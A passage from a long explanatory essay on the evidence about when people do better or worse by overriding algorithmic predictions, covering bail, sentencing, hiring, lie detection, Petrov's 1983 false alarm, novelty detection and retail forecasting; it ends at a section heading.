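Studies in Quebec also found no benefit. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) looked at 597 young people assessed with the youth version of the questionnaire. Staff overrode the score in 32.5 percent of cases, and the overrides did not make it more accurate. Nearly all the overrides raised the risk level. By these figures, staff lowered it for only about 13 young people, too few to tell whether downward overrides work. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism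 Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) used a larger sample of 3,646 people and found that upward and downward overrides had different results, which is a reason not to judge them together.

Staff may make some of these overrides to change how a person is managed, not because they predict a different risk. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2023) found that overrides were rare among 15,744 adult offenders in Quebec and clustered in a few combinations of circumstances. Frechette and Lussier think staff override when the predicted risk doesn't match how staff believe the person should be managed. An officer might accept that a violent offender is unlikely to reoffend but still want close supervision, and the simplest way to get it is to change the risk level. Counting that override as a failed prediction would be a mistake, although it leaves a misleading risk level in the file.

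Supervision can also make a good override look bad. If an officer correctly sees that a man is dangerous and raises his risk level, the extra supervision may prevent the offence, and the records will show a high-risk man who didn't offend. But under closer supervision, he is also more likely to be caught breaking a rule. None of these studies assigned overrides at random, so they provide weaker evidence than the bail study does that overriding causes harm.

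### Hiring managers and lie detection

Private firms have had similar results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers but let managers hire against its recommendations. An earlier version of the paper reported that hires stayed about 15 percent longer after the test was introduced. The managers who overruled the test most often made worse hires on average.

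A manager with few good applicants has to hire some who did badly on the test, and would look like a poor judge of people for that reason alone, so Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who had similar applicants. Managers might also accept shorter tenure to get more productive workers. But ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, a recruitment trade press article, reports that the researchers looked at performance as well as tenure, in a sample of 300,000 hires.

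In an experiment on lie detection, people who could override a good system did much worse than the system would have done alone. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to read statements about events such as surgery or a car accident and decide whether each was true. Half of the statements were lies. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector, on a scale from a confident "lie" to a confident "true", and participants answered on the same scale. The researchers knew which statements were true and made the verdicts correct 89 percent of the time for some participants and 54 percent for others.

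When participants could change the more accurate AI's verdicts, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.76. With the less accurate AI, the AUC was 0.57 after their changes, compared with 0.54 for the AI alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Participants mostly resisted accusations. On a 100-point scale, they moved the accurate AI's "lie" verdicts an average of 17 points towards "true", but its "true" verdicts only 3 points towards "lie". Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest and see a downside to accusing someone. That could make some of these changes value overrides, since a person may think it worse to call an honest person a liar than to believe a lie. But a reluctance to accuse can't explain the fall in AUC, which depends only on how the statements rank against each other. Softening every accusation in the same way would have left the ranking unchanged,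 so AUC fell because participants believed the wrong statements.

People also moved further from the AI's verdict when it was more confident. Some of that distance is expected, because a very confident verdict is at the end of the scale and any moderate answer is far from it.

Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) that had similar results. A computer model detected lies with 69 percent accuracy, but when people could adjust or overrule it, accuracy fell to about chance.

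### Why routine overrides fail

Much of the problem is inconsistency. A person given the same facts on two different days will often decide differently, and at most one of those decisions can be right. A formula gives the same answer every time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who trained a program to predict bail judges' decisions. The program learned the judges' habits, including the bad ones, but applied them consistently. It was given no data on which defendants went on to offend, yet following its predictions would have reduced crime more than the judges' actual decisions did.

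The mid-Atlantic study allows a rough estimate of how much judges' inconsistency raises misconduct. The misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points higher under the weaker judges than under the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues could trace about one point of that gap to regular habits, such as jailing people from out of state. The other 2.5 points came from decisions that followed no pattern they could find. Some of those decisions may reflect facts that nobody recorded, but if so, the judges were using those facts badly.

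People also give some facts too much weight. In the study by Kleinberg and colleagues, judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and jail low-risk people accused of something serious. Wormith and colleagues found that the staff who changed sex offenders' risk levels relied on characteristics unrelated to risk.

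Vivid events make both problems worse. Angelova and colleagues studied how judges acted after hearing the case of someone who had been released and then arrested for murder or another serious violent crime. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case gave no information about the next defendant. But release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts before returning to normal. They fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white ones. The better judges showed no clear reaction. Jailing more people did not measurably reduce misconduct among those released, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest reduction.

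Public pressure can instead make judges override less often. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same economists found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct rates changed little, so overriding less often did not by itself improve decisions much.

Most people who override predictions also never learn whether they were right. A bail judge who jails someone gets no feedback, and when a released defendant is arrested again, a different judge usually hears the case. A manager never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Without feedback, people can keep thinking they are better than the system. In the lie-detection experiment, participants who thought they were better than the AI changed its verdicts more.

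Feedback seems to help, at least in simple tasks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare several experiments in which ordinary people predicted reoffending from short descriptions. People did relatively well in the experiment that told them after each case whether they had been right, and considerably worse in the others. But none of Goldberg's diagnosticians could match the rule even after 4,000 practice judgments on cases with the correct diagnosis on the back. His team gave them this practice before showing them the rule's results.

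### Whether the studies leave out what experts know

A defender of expert judgment could repeat Recht's objection that a person who sees only what the formula sees can hardly beat it. Goldberg's diagnosticians never met the patients, and the participants in the lie-detection experiment couldn't ask the writer questions.

This is a fair criticism of the laboratory studies, but people in the field studies had information that the systems did not use. The bail judges had a report with many additional facts, and the hiring managers could use whatever they knew about their applicants and the job. Most of these judges and managers still did worse than the systems.

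Leaving information out can even help people judge better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an argument by Goel and colleagues (2021) that laboratory studies make human judgment look better than it is in practice. Participants get a few relevant facts in the same format every time, whereas a real judge has to pick them out from police reports, victims' statements and clinical opinions. Laboratory studies omit some useful knowledge, but much of what they omit is noise.

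A stronger form of the objection is that the judges had too little time. The bail judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes and took place by video. They rarely questioned the defendant, the prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender said little. The judges had private information, but only the kind that could be recorded on a form. The study can't rule out that a judge who spent an hour on each case would do better.

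The 10 percent of judges who did better than the algorithm are the best evidence that private information can improve decisions, even in a rushed hearing, though treatment and supervision may explain part of their success. But a court can't easily tell who these judges are. Even with more than three years of data, most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them, and a judge's confidence doesn't help.

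The evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, in which Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most of doctors' departures from treatment guidelines. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Perhaps doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit, and use that knowledge most carefully for their own families. Or they may trust their own judgment too much, as Goldberg's experts did.

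## Recognising a case the system was not built for

Because novel cases are rare, even a few false alarms can cancel out the benefit of catching them. Still, Meehl never doubted that people should overrule the formula when the professor breaks a leg. His 1957 article *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* explains why a broken leg is such a good reason to do so, and the explanation works as a test for other cases.

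### Meehl's four marks

Anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and two doctors looking at the X-ray will almost always agree. The link to the outcome is nearly certain, because hardly anyone goes to the cinema hours after breaking a leg. The effect doesn't depend on what else is true of the professor, since a broken leg keeps a film lover at home as surely as anyone else. And nobody needs a doubtful theory to work out that the professor will stay in. A person who wants to override a prediction because of some unusual fact can therefore ask:

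- Could someone else check the fact and get the same answer?
- When this fact is true, does the outcome almost always go the same way?
- Would the fact have the same effect whatever else is true of the case?
- Does the conclusion follow without a theory that experts dispute?

The hospital letter about the paralysed burglary defendant passes on all four. Meehl's patient Jones, whose formula score gives him a 0.75 chance of success, is a contrasting case. Suppose his clinician expects failure because Jones described a dream that seems to show resentment of his father, and the clinician thinks he will come to resent the therapist too. Jones did describe the dream, but another clinician might interpret it differently. Many patients who resent their therapists get better. The effect of any resentment will depend on how Jones handles anger and on who treats him, and the clinician's reasoning relies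 on a disputed theory of how patients transfer feelings from parents to therapists.

A chain of events is less likely than any single step in it. Say there is a 70 percent chance that the dream shows resentment, a 70 percent chance that Jones would then turn it on the therapist, and a 70 percent chance that this would ruin the treatment. The chance of all three is only 34 percent. Otherwise Jones has his usual 25 percent chance of failing, so his overall chance of failure is about 51 percent. That is barely enough to change the prediction, and it assumes the clinician's three guesses are accurate.

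A case can also be novel without giving anyone a reason to predict something different. The broken leg makes the formula's prediction worthless and shows what to predict instead. The Virginia defendant charged with arson had no criminal record, which an officer could check, but the lack of a record doesn't make any outcome nearly certain. If a tool's score is based on too few such defendants, the officer has a reason to distrust it but still doesn't know whether it is too high or too low.

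### Petrov and the five missiles

The most famous override of a warning system fits Meehl's test less well than its reputation suggests. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when a satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. His centre had to validate such warnings before they went to the main command centre. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest" and that his instructions were to go by the computer readouts. He reported a malfunction instead, and no missiles came.

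Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that he believed the United States would begin a war with a massive attack, so five missiles were too few. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. He also told the BBC that the alert looked suspiciously clear because it had passed 28 or 29 separate checks.

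Other officers could have confirmed the number of missiles and the silence of the radar, so Petrov's reasons have the first of Meehl's marks but not the others. Ground radar could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, about 15 minutes later than the satellites could detect a launch, so it would also have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack. What five missiles meant depended on other circumstances, such as whether more would follow, and on a theory about American strategy. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50.

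A simple argument from past frequencies would have made Petrov more confident that the alarm was false. Suppose a real attack comes on one night in 100,000 and a new satellite system gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Then about 99 percent of alarms are false. But the same argument applies to every alarm, and if officers always acted on it, the system would be useless. At odds of 50-50, both answers are equally likely to be right, so the choice depends on which mistake would be worse. Petrov's decision was therefore partly a value override. It may not have been the only thing that prevented a war, since officers above him would still have had to assess the warning.

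It was also a novelty override, because the inputs were wrong. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, where it looked like the glow of rocket exhaust. Around the autumn equinox, the sun, the base and the satellite could line up closely enough for this to happen. So the alarm was probably worthless for a specific reason that nobody in the bunker knew. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

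### Four sources of novelty

A broken leg, a pandemic, a new product or a faulty satellite reading can make a prediction unreliable. People notice some of these cases more easily than a novelty detector, a program that checks whether new inputs look unlike the ones used to build the system, but the detector is better at catching others.

| Source of novelty | Example | How it shows itself | Who will probably notice first |
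|---|---|---|---|
| Rare fact | A defendant has a stroke | One case has a decisive fact that the system has no entry for | A person |
| Changed world | A pandemic begins | Many cases change at about the same time | A person if the cause is public, a detector if the change is slow |
| Too few past cases | A shop starts selling a new part | The record is short, or few past cases resemble it | A detector |
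| Faulty inputs | A file includes another man's missed court date | An input conflicts with the original record or a second source | A person with the records, or a detector if the value is impossible |

A detector that works only from the system's inputs can't pick up a rare fact that those inputs leave out. The professor's Friday record looks normal on the night of the broken leg, so a person who knows about the injury has the advantage. The program has the advantage when the problem is too few past cases. It can count the arson defendants with blank records in the data, whereas an officer who has met one or two may think them rarer than they are. A program can also easily reject a faulty input such as an age of 200, but it can miss a zero that should have been a three, because the zero looks like a clean record.

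People often notice a change in the world long before it appears in the data. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) uses 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. An AI model checked the images for 14 conditions. Its average accuracy hardly changed during the first wave, so tracking accuracy would have missed the new disease. A detector that compared recent images and model outputs with older ones picked up the change, but with a delay, and by then everyone in the hospital knew about the pandemic.

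The detector also needed a lot of data. When Kore and colleagues simulated an increase in the share of male patients, the detector never caught it with 500 X-rays. With 4,000, which a small clinic could take months to produce, it detected a 40 percent increase. Its sensitivity also varied by age group, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. A 5 percent increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger it, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30 percent.

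Noticing a change is not enough to justify overriding the system. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* examined a model that predicted which emergency patients a British hospital would admit. When the pandemic began, patients were older on average, and fewer walked in with wounds. Yet the study found no statistically significant drop in accuracy in the first few weeks, and only a small one over the pandemic as a whole. A doctor who dismissed the model in March 2020 because of these changes would have overridden predictions that were mostly as good as before.

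Outcomes can also change when the inputs do not. If a court starts sending text-message reminders, fewer defendants will miss their hearings, even though the defendants look the same as last year's. A detector that monitors only inputs will not flag the change. It will eventually show up in the outcomes, but the clerk who sends the messages knows about it on the first day.

### How novelty detectors work and what they miss

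Researchers have studied novelty detectors most thoroughly for programs that label images. Such a program turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called features, and uses them to calculate a probability for each label it has learned. The simplest detector looks at the highest of these probabilities and flags the picture if it is too low. Another common kind measures how far the picture's features are from those of the training pictures. If z is the picture's list of features, μ_c is the average list for label c, and Σ describes how the features normally vary together, one widely used distance is

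smallest value, over all labels c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The detector flags the picture if this number is above a chosen threshold.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that both methods can fail badly. Low confidence means that no single label clearly fits best, which is different from the picture being new. A program trained to tell cats from dogs might confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has the features the program uses to tell dogs from cats. *CORE* (2026) likewise says that a detector that uses only the final label scores cannot flag a novel picture that gets a confident label.

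Measuring a new case's distance from familiar ones can miss that it is new, because the program may never have learned the features that would set it apart. Li and colleagues trained a program on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily. The distance method separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

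Detectors also raise false alarms over pictures that are ordinary but hard to label. A photograph of several objects may fit several labels, so the program's confidence in any one of them is low. When Li and colleagues tested how well confidence-based detectors could tell such photographs from novel ones, the detectors had an AUC of only about 0.6.

A detector's threshold determines how many false alarms it raises. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with thresholds set to accept 95 percent of ordinary images. On average, they also accepted more than 60 percent of novel images. If a detector performed like this on 1,000 cases, 10 of them novel, it would flag about 50 routine cases and at most four novel ones, so fewer than one in 12 flagged cases would be novel. That might be accurate enough for choosing which cases to review,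 but not for reversing decisions automatically.

Detection improved only slowly as models got larger. Even with the largest model tested, a detector trained on labelled examples of the novel images fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUC, and ordinary detectors aren't trained on such examples. Another remedy is to train the program with an extra label for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a program for recognising keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of other things. The program then correctly treated bottles and cans as something else but did poorly on hamsters and mice, so designers would have to guess in advance what kinds of unfamiliar things it would meet.

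### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Faulty inputs to a risk-scoring tool gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people resist wrong scores on the job. When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk cases, the tool displays a "mandatory" label, and workers need a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation. The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so some workers had seen the wrong scores.

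In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases with a mandatory label, but only 57 percent of those wrongly given that label.

Workers did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose risk the tool had underestimated and about 30 percent of the others. These decisions seem to have been good, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15 percent of the others in that score range. When the tool had overestimated the risk, workers corrected for it much less, except at the top of the scale.

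These workers could hear the call and look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Their decisions followed the risk scores more closely after the tool arrived, so they did pay attention to it. But families who belonged in the mandatory group were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared on the screen, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

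There is no sign that workers noticed the glitch, and they didn't need to. If a caller describes something alarming and the records show several earlier reports, a worker will lean towards an investigation whether the score is 8 or 18. Workers also didn't override only the errors, since they declined about a third of all mandatory cases, most of which probably had correct labels. Workers could get the same facts another way, and this protected families from the glitch. A worker who saw only the score could not have protected families this way, and one who also saw the tool's corrupted inputs might have trusted those inputs and never opened the original file.

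De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention a study of sentencing in Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. The hotline workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Perhaps people catch an error most easily when correcting it leads to a decision they were already inclined to make.

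### When the AI has had no similar cases

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) deliberately tested AI on cases unlike those in its training data. They suspected that earlier experiments had favoured AI by leaving such cases out. They trained one model on defendants aged 25 or over to predict who would miss court or be arrested again before trial, then tested it on younger defendants as well. A second model predicted reoffending within two years, with the age split at 26. A third predicted people's professions from online biographies after training only on the longer ones.

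About 1,300 people recruited online took part in each task. Each judged 10 in-distribution and 10 out-of-distribution cases, and some had the AI's help. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when people and the AI worked separately.

| Task | People, in-distribution | AI, in-distribution | People, out-of-distribution | AI, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct before trial | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
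| Reoffending within two years | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

On cases similar to the AI's training data, people with the AI's help were less accurate than the AI alone in all three tasks. On cases that differed from the training data, they were sometimes slightly more accurate than the AI in the two crime tasks, but none of those gains was statistically significant. In the biography task, they were still clearly less accurate than the AI.

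On the crime tasks, the gap closed because the AI got worse, though people got worse too. Half the defendants were in each group, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. Participants followed the AI's wrong predictions less often for the younger defendants, so they had some sense that its patterns no longer applied. Letting them change a defendant's details and watch the prediction change didn't improve their accuracy, but it made them more likely to focus on age and race.

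Liu and colleagues tested whether general knowledge of the world is enough for people to beat a model outside its training data, and for these tasks it was barely enough to match the model. The experiment provides little evidence about broken-leg cases, where a person knows a decisive fact that the model lacks, because participants had the same few facts as the model and couldn't discover any others. They were also members of the public, not judges. The models simply added up weighted inputs, and a modern AI system trained on much more varied data would have fewer gaps in its training.

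### New car parts and old ones

Two experiments at car-parts retailers tested people with more than general knowledge. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran the earlier one, reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020). The retailer's tool recommended poorly selling products for removal from its stores. The retailer's buyers, who choose what the stores stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations. For a year, randomly chosen stores followed the tool while others followed the buyers' decisions.

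The buyers' overrides reduced profit by 5.77 percent overall. But they raised profit by more than 23 percent on products in their growth stage, meaning those new to the market, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). These products were a small minority, so the gains on them didn't make up for the losses on older ones.

The tool had little sales history for new parts, but the buyers knew where to get other information. Dealers handle repairs while a car is under warranty and get parts directly from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers learn early which parts are failing. The buyers told the researchers that they often talked to the manufacturers. For older parts, the tool already had years of sales data, and the buyers' overrides were mostly routine.

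The later experiment seems to contradict the overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Dayton Steele let merchants at a parts chain change the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. The merchants' changes raised profit by an average of 4.92 percent compared with leaving everything to the algorithm.

The two experiments had consistent results for new products. According to the web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, the merchants' changes reduced the average squared forecast error for growth-stage products from 5.98 to 2.35. For established products, the error stayed at about 2.25. But new products can't explain the whole difference between the experiments, because they made up only 521 of the 17,476 products in the later one. The appendix's figures imply that roughly 70 percent of the total gain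 came from established products.

The form of the override probably matters. In the earlier experiment, buyers could only keep or drop products that the tool had already identified as poor sellers, so each veto kept one of those products on the shelf. In the later experiment, merchants could raise or lower a forecast by any amount, and the algorithm still calculated how much each store should stock. A merchant who had heard something from a supplier could adjust the forecast to reflect it without having to work out the stock levels.

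Kesavan and colleagues show what it takes for such adjustments to work. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the merchant's change to it. If the changes don't shift forecasts up or down on average, they reduce the spread of the errors only when

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η)

For merchants' changes to improve forecasts, every 10 units they add must correspond to a forecast that was more than five units too low on average. The equivalent rule for yes-or-no overrides is that more than half must be right. In the experiment, the variance of the changes was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so for every 10 units the merchants added, the forecast had been nearly nine units too low on average. Random changes would have made the forecasts worse, so the merchants must have had useful information.

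They also seem to have used it where the most money was at stake. The 10% of products with the highest gross margins produced about two-thirds of the net gain, and the top 20% produced nearly all of it. Some lower-margin products became less profitable. Among established products, merchants made larger changes to the high-margin ones, and there is weak evidence that their forecasts for those products improved slightly. In the earlier experiment, a list of poor sellers would have given buyers fewer chances to make that kind of gain.

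These explanations are plausible, but neither experiment tested both kinds of override on the same products. Until an experiment does, it will be hard to say how much of the later gain came from letting merchants correct the forecast instead of the decision, and how much from giving them better products to work on.

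## Overriding because the system's goal is wrong

The merchants who corrected sales forecasts wanted more profit, and so did the company whose algorithm they were correcting. A person making a value override has a different goal from the system's. A risk score estimates the chance of a new crime but doesn't determine how high that chance must be to justify prison.

### One prediction, two defensible decisions

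Suppose a judge has to choose between prison and probation for a thief, and wants to prevent crime without imprisoning anyone needlessly. If the thief has a probability p of reoffending, prison is a mistake with probability 1 − p and probation is a mistake with probability p. Multiplying each probability by the cost of that mistake gives the expected cost of each choice. Prison has the lower expected cost when

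p > cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly not acting)

Acting here means sending the thief to prison. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, as in the break-even rule for yes-or-no predictions.

Now suppose two judges agree that the thief has a 30 percent chance of reoffending. The stricter judge thinks a new crime is three times as bad as a needless prison term, so the threshold for prison is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent, and the thief goes to prison. The lenient judge thinks a new crime is only one and a half times as bad, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40 percent, and the thief gets probation.

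For 100 such thieves, prison for all would mean 70 needless prison terms, and probation for all would mean 30 new crimes. The stricter judge considers 30 crimes as bad as 90 needless terms, and so prefers prison. The more lenient judge considers them as bad as 45, and so prefers probation. Neither judge is wrong, and more accurate data would make them agree only if it moved the risk below 25 percent or above 40.

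People sometimes set a tool's cutoff without weighing the harms of its mistakes. Virginia set the cutoff for one of its sentencing tools so that a quarter of the defendants would fall below it. A judge who disagrees with a cutoff like that may be the first person to consider how bad each kind of mistake would be.

A judge can also use different thresholds for different people. One who thinks imprisoning a 19-year-old is worse than imprisoning a 40-year-old might set the threshold at 40 percent for the younger defendant and 25 percent for the older one.

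### Virginia's judges and young defendants

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of keeping 25 percent of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and in July 2002 it introduced a risk score statewide to help choose which ones. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines what judges did with the score.

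The score was for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If a defendant scored below the cutoff, the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation or a shorter jail term, but the judge could ignore the recommendation. Being under 30 added 13 points, while having been locked up five or more times as an adult added only nine.

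The recommendations did influence sentences. Defendants just above the cutoff were six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. But judges followed the recommendation for an alternative punishment in only 44 percent of cases.

Judges were six to seven percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 from jail or prison than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. This was true both below the cutoff and above it, where judges spared only 16 percent of defendants overall.

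To measure the effect of this leniency, Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after the tool's introduction, using defendants who weren't eligible for a score to account for other changes over time. The tool increased young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older defendants. The researchers then simulated full compliance by judges, in which everyone below the cutoff avoided jail and prison and everyone above it got the typical sentence for their score and guideline sentence. In the simulation, young defendants' relative chance of incarceration rose by 15 points, so the judges' discretion prevented almost three-quarters of the increase.

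Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also conclude in the published article that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. The size of the effect depends on how full compliance is defined. Under four definitions in their *Online Appendix* (2023), the increase ranges from about 8 to 16 points, compared with an actual increase of between 4 and 5. The lowest of the four estimates assumes that low-scoring defendants who faced prison would get a year in jail instead of going free.

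These figures compare young defendants with older ones, so they don't necessarily mean more young people would have been locked up. When the simulation spares every low-scoring defendant incarceration and changes no other sentences, the incarceration rate falls by about 19 points overall, and young defendants do about 12 points worse than older ones. By those figures, the rate for young defendants would still have fallen by at least seven points. The judges spared some young people with high scores, but they also locked up many people of all ages for whom the tool had recommended an alternative.

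Stevenson and Doleac infer the judges' motives from their sentences. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are more impulsive and less to blame. Every state has a separate justice system for minors, and some states extend special treatment to offenders as old as 21 or 25. The judges were also more lenient with women and the unemployed, which fits a motive of mercy. Their departures from the tool didn't follow a second risk score that the researchers built, so there is no sign that the judges were spotting low-risk people whom the tool had missed.

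Some judges may simply have distrusted the tool, with good reason. Its AUC was 0.579, not far above the 0.5 expected from random scores, and the researchers' own model did little better with more data. One Virginia judge, explaining why he ignored the score, said "I also don't go to psychics". The published article rightly describes the judges' departures as only "suggestive of alternative objectives".

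A judge can't make allowances for youth without knowing how much it contributed to the score. Stevenson and Slobogin's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (2018) argues that youth raises the risk of a new crime but lowers the blame for the last one. It found that age alone could explain almost 60 percent of the variation in a widely used score for violent reoffending. According to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), the study also found that 18-year-olds' scores were on average twice as high as those of 40-year-olds. The label "high risk" sounds like a judgment of someone's character, so a judge who sees only the label may unintentionally punish a teenager more harshly for being young.

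### What reoffending rates leave out

Virginia's tool had no detectable effect on reoffending, and Stevenson and Doleac think judges' leniency towards young people is part of the reason. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so a tool can't prevent as much crime if judges refuse to lock up young people. The overrides failed if judged only by how much crime they prevented, but the judges had other goals too.

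Suppose a court has 100 prison places for 200 offenders. Half are under 23 and each have a 35 percent chance of reoffending, while the older half each have a 30 percent chance. A tool that minimises crime would imprison the young, leaving 30 expected crimes among the older offenders on probation. A judge who thinks the young are less to blame would imprison the older offenders instead, which raises the expected number of crimes to 35.

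The judge may have known the risks exactly and accepted five more crimes to keep 100 young people out of prison. A legislature might think five more crimes too many, but better forecasts wouldn't change the judge's decision. Someone who evaluated the judge on reoffending alone would count the five extra crimes and conclude that the judge had misjudged who was dangerous. Comparing judges at equal release rates doesn't solve this problem, because the judge and the tool both release 100 people.

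Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) say an evaluation has omitted-payoff bias when it scores people only on the outcome an algorithm predicts, although those people were also pursuing other goals. In the paper's simulation of bail decisions, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24 percent without increasing the number of people in jail. The researchers also checked that the algorithm could reduce violent crime and racial disparities at the same time.

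Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges are reluctant to jail teenagers and young adults at bail hearings too, which would mean that earlier studies overestimated how badly judges predict. This reluctance probably explains some of the errors, but it can't explain why the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic study were more likely to jail people who had no phone number.

People can also use the goals that a tool leaves out as an excuse, since almost any bad decision serves some goal that nobody measured. A researcher can check this by comparing people who are alike in the respect the judge claims to care about. If a judge says youth explains the decisions, the researcher can look only at defendants under 23 and see whether the judge imprisons the riskier ones. If the judge's choices are still worse than the tool's, youth doesn't explain the difference.

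Moral reasons often come with factual claims that researchers can test. A judge might spare young people prison because she thinks they deserve less blame, or because she thinks prison would make them worse criminals. Stevenson and Doleac tested the claim about prison by comparing defendants on either side of the cutoff. Those just above it spent more time locked up and were eight percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years, and six points less likely within seven. The results for defendants under 23 pointed the same way but were too imprecise to be conclusive. The study therefore doesn't support the belief that prison makes young thieves more dangerous, and it can't refute the moral view that they deserve less punishment.

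### Mercy for some defendants only

Among defendants with high scores, the same Virginia judges were about three percentage points less likely to spare a Black defendant from jail or prison than a white defendant with a similar score and guideline sentence. That gap is large because the judges spared only 16 percent of the high-scoring group.

The *Online Appendix* reports a similar pattern in sentence length. Black defendants got sentences about an eighth longer than other defendants who had the same judge, risk score and guideline sentence. The comparison also controls for a second risk score that used race as a predictor, so a measured difference in reoffending rates is unlikely to explain the gap. In the same comparison, defendants under 23 got sentences almost a quarter shorter.

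Prejudice and mercy both appear in the threshold formula as different thresholds for different people. A judge who thinks needless prison is worse for a 19-year-old has a higher threshold for imprisoning the young. If a judge cares less about needlessly imprisoning Black defendants, the threshold for them is lower, even if the judge would never describe it that way. The formula can't show which difference is justified.

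The economist Alex Albright found a related problem in bail decisions. When an algorithm recommended leniency, officials treated Black and white defendants with identical risk scores even more differently. A recommendation gives officials a reason to be lenient, and they can accept that reason more readily for some people than others.

Removing judges' discretion in Virginia would have ended this unequal leniency, but it might not have helped Black defendants. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to score below the cutoff than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence, partly because the score counted employment, marital status and past incarceration. In simulations of full compliance, the change in Black defendants' chance of incarceration relative to white defendants ranged from a decrease of about two percentage points to an increase of about three, depending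 on how full compliance was defined.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased AI

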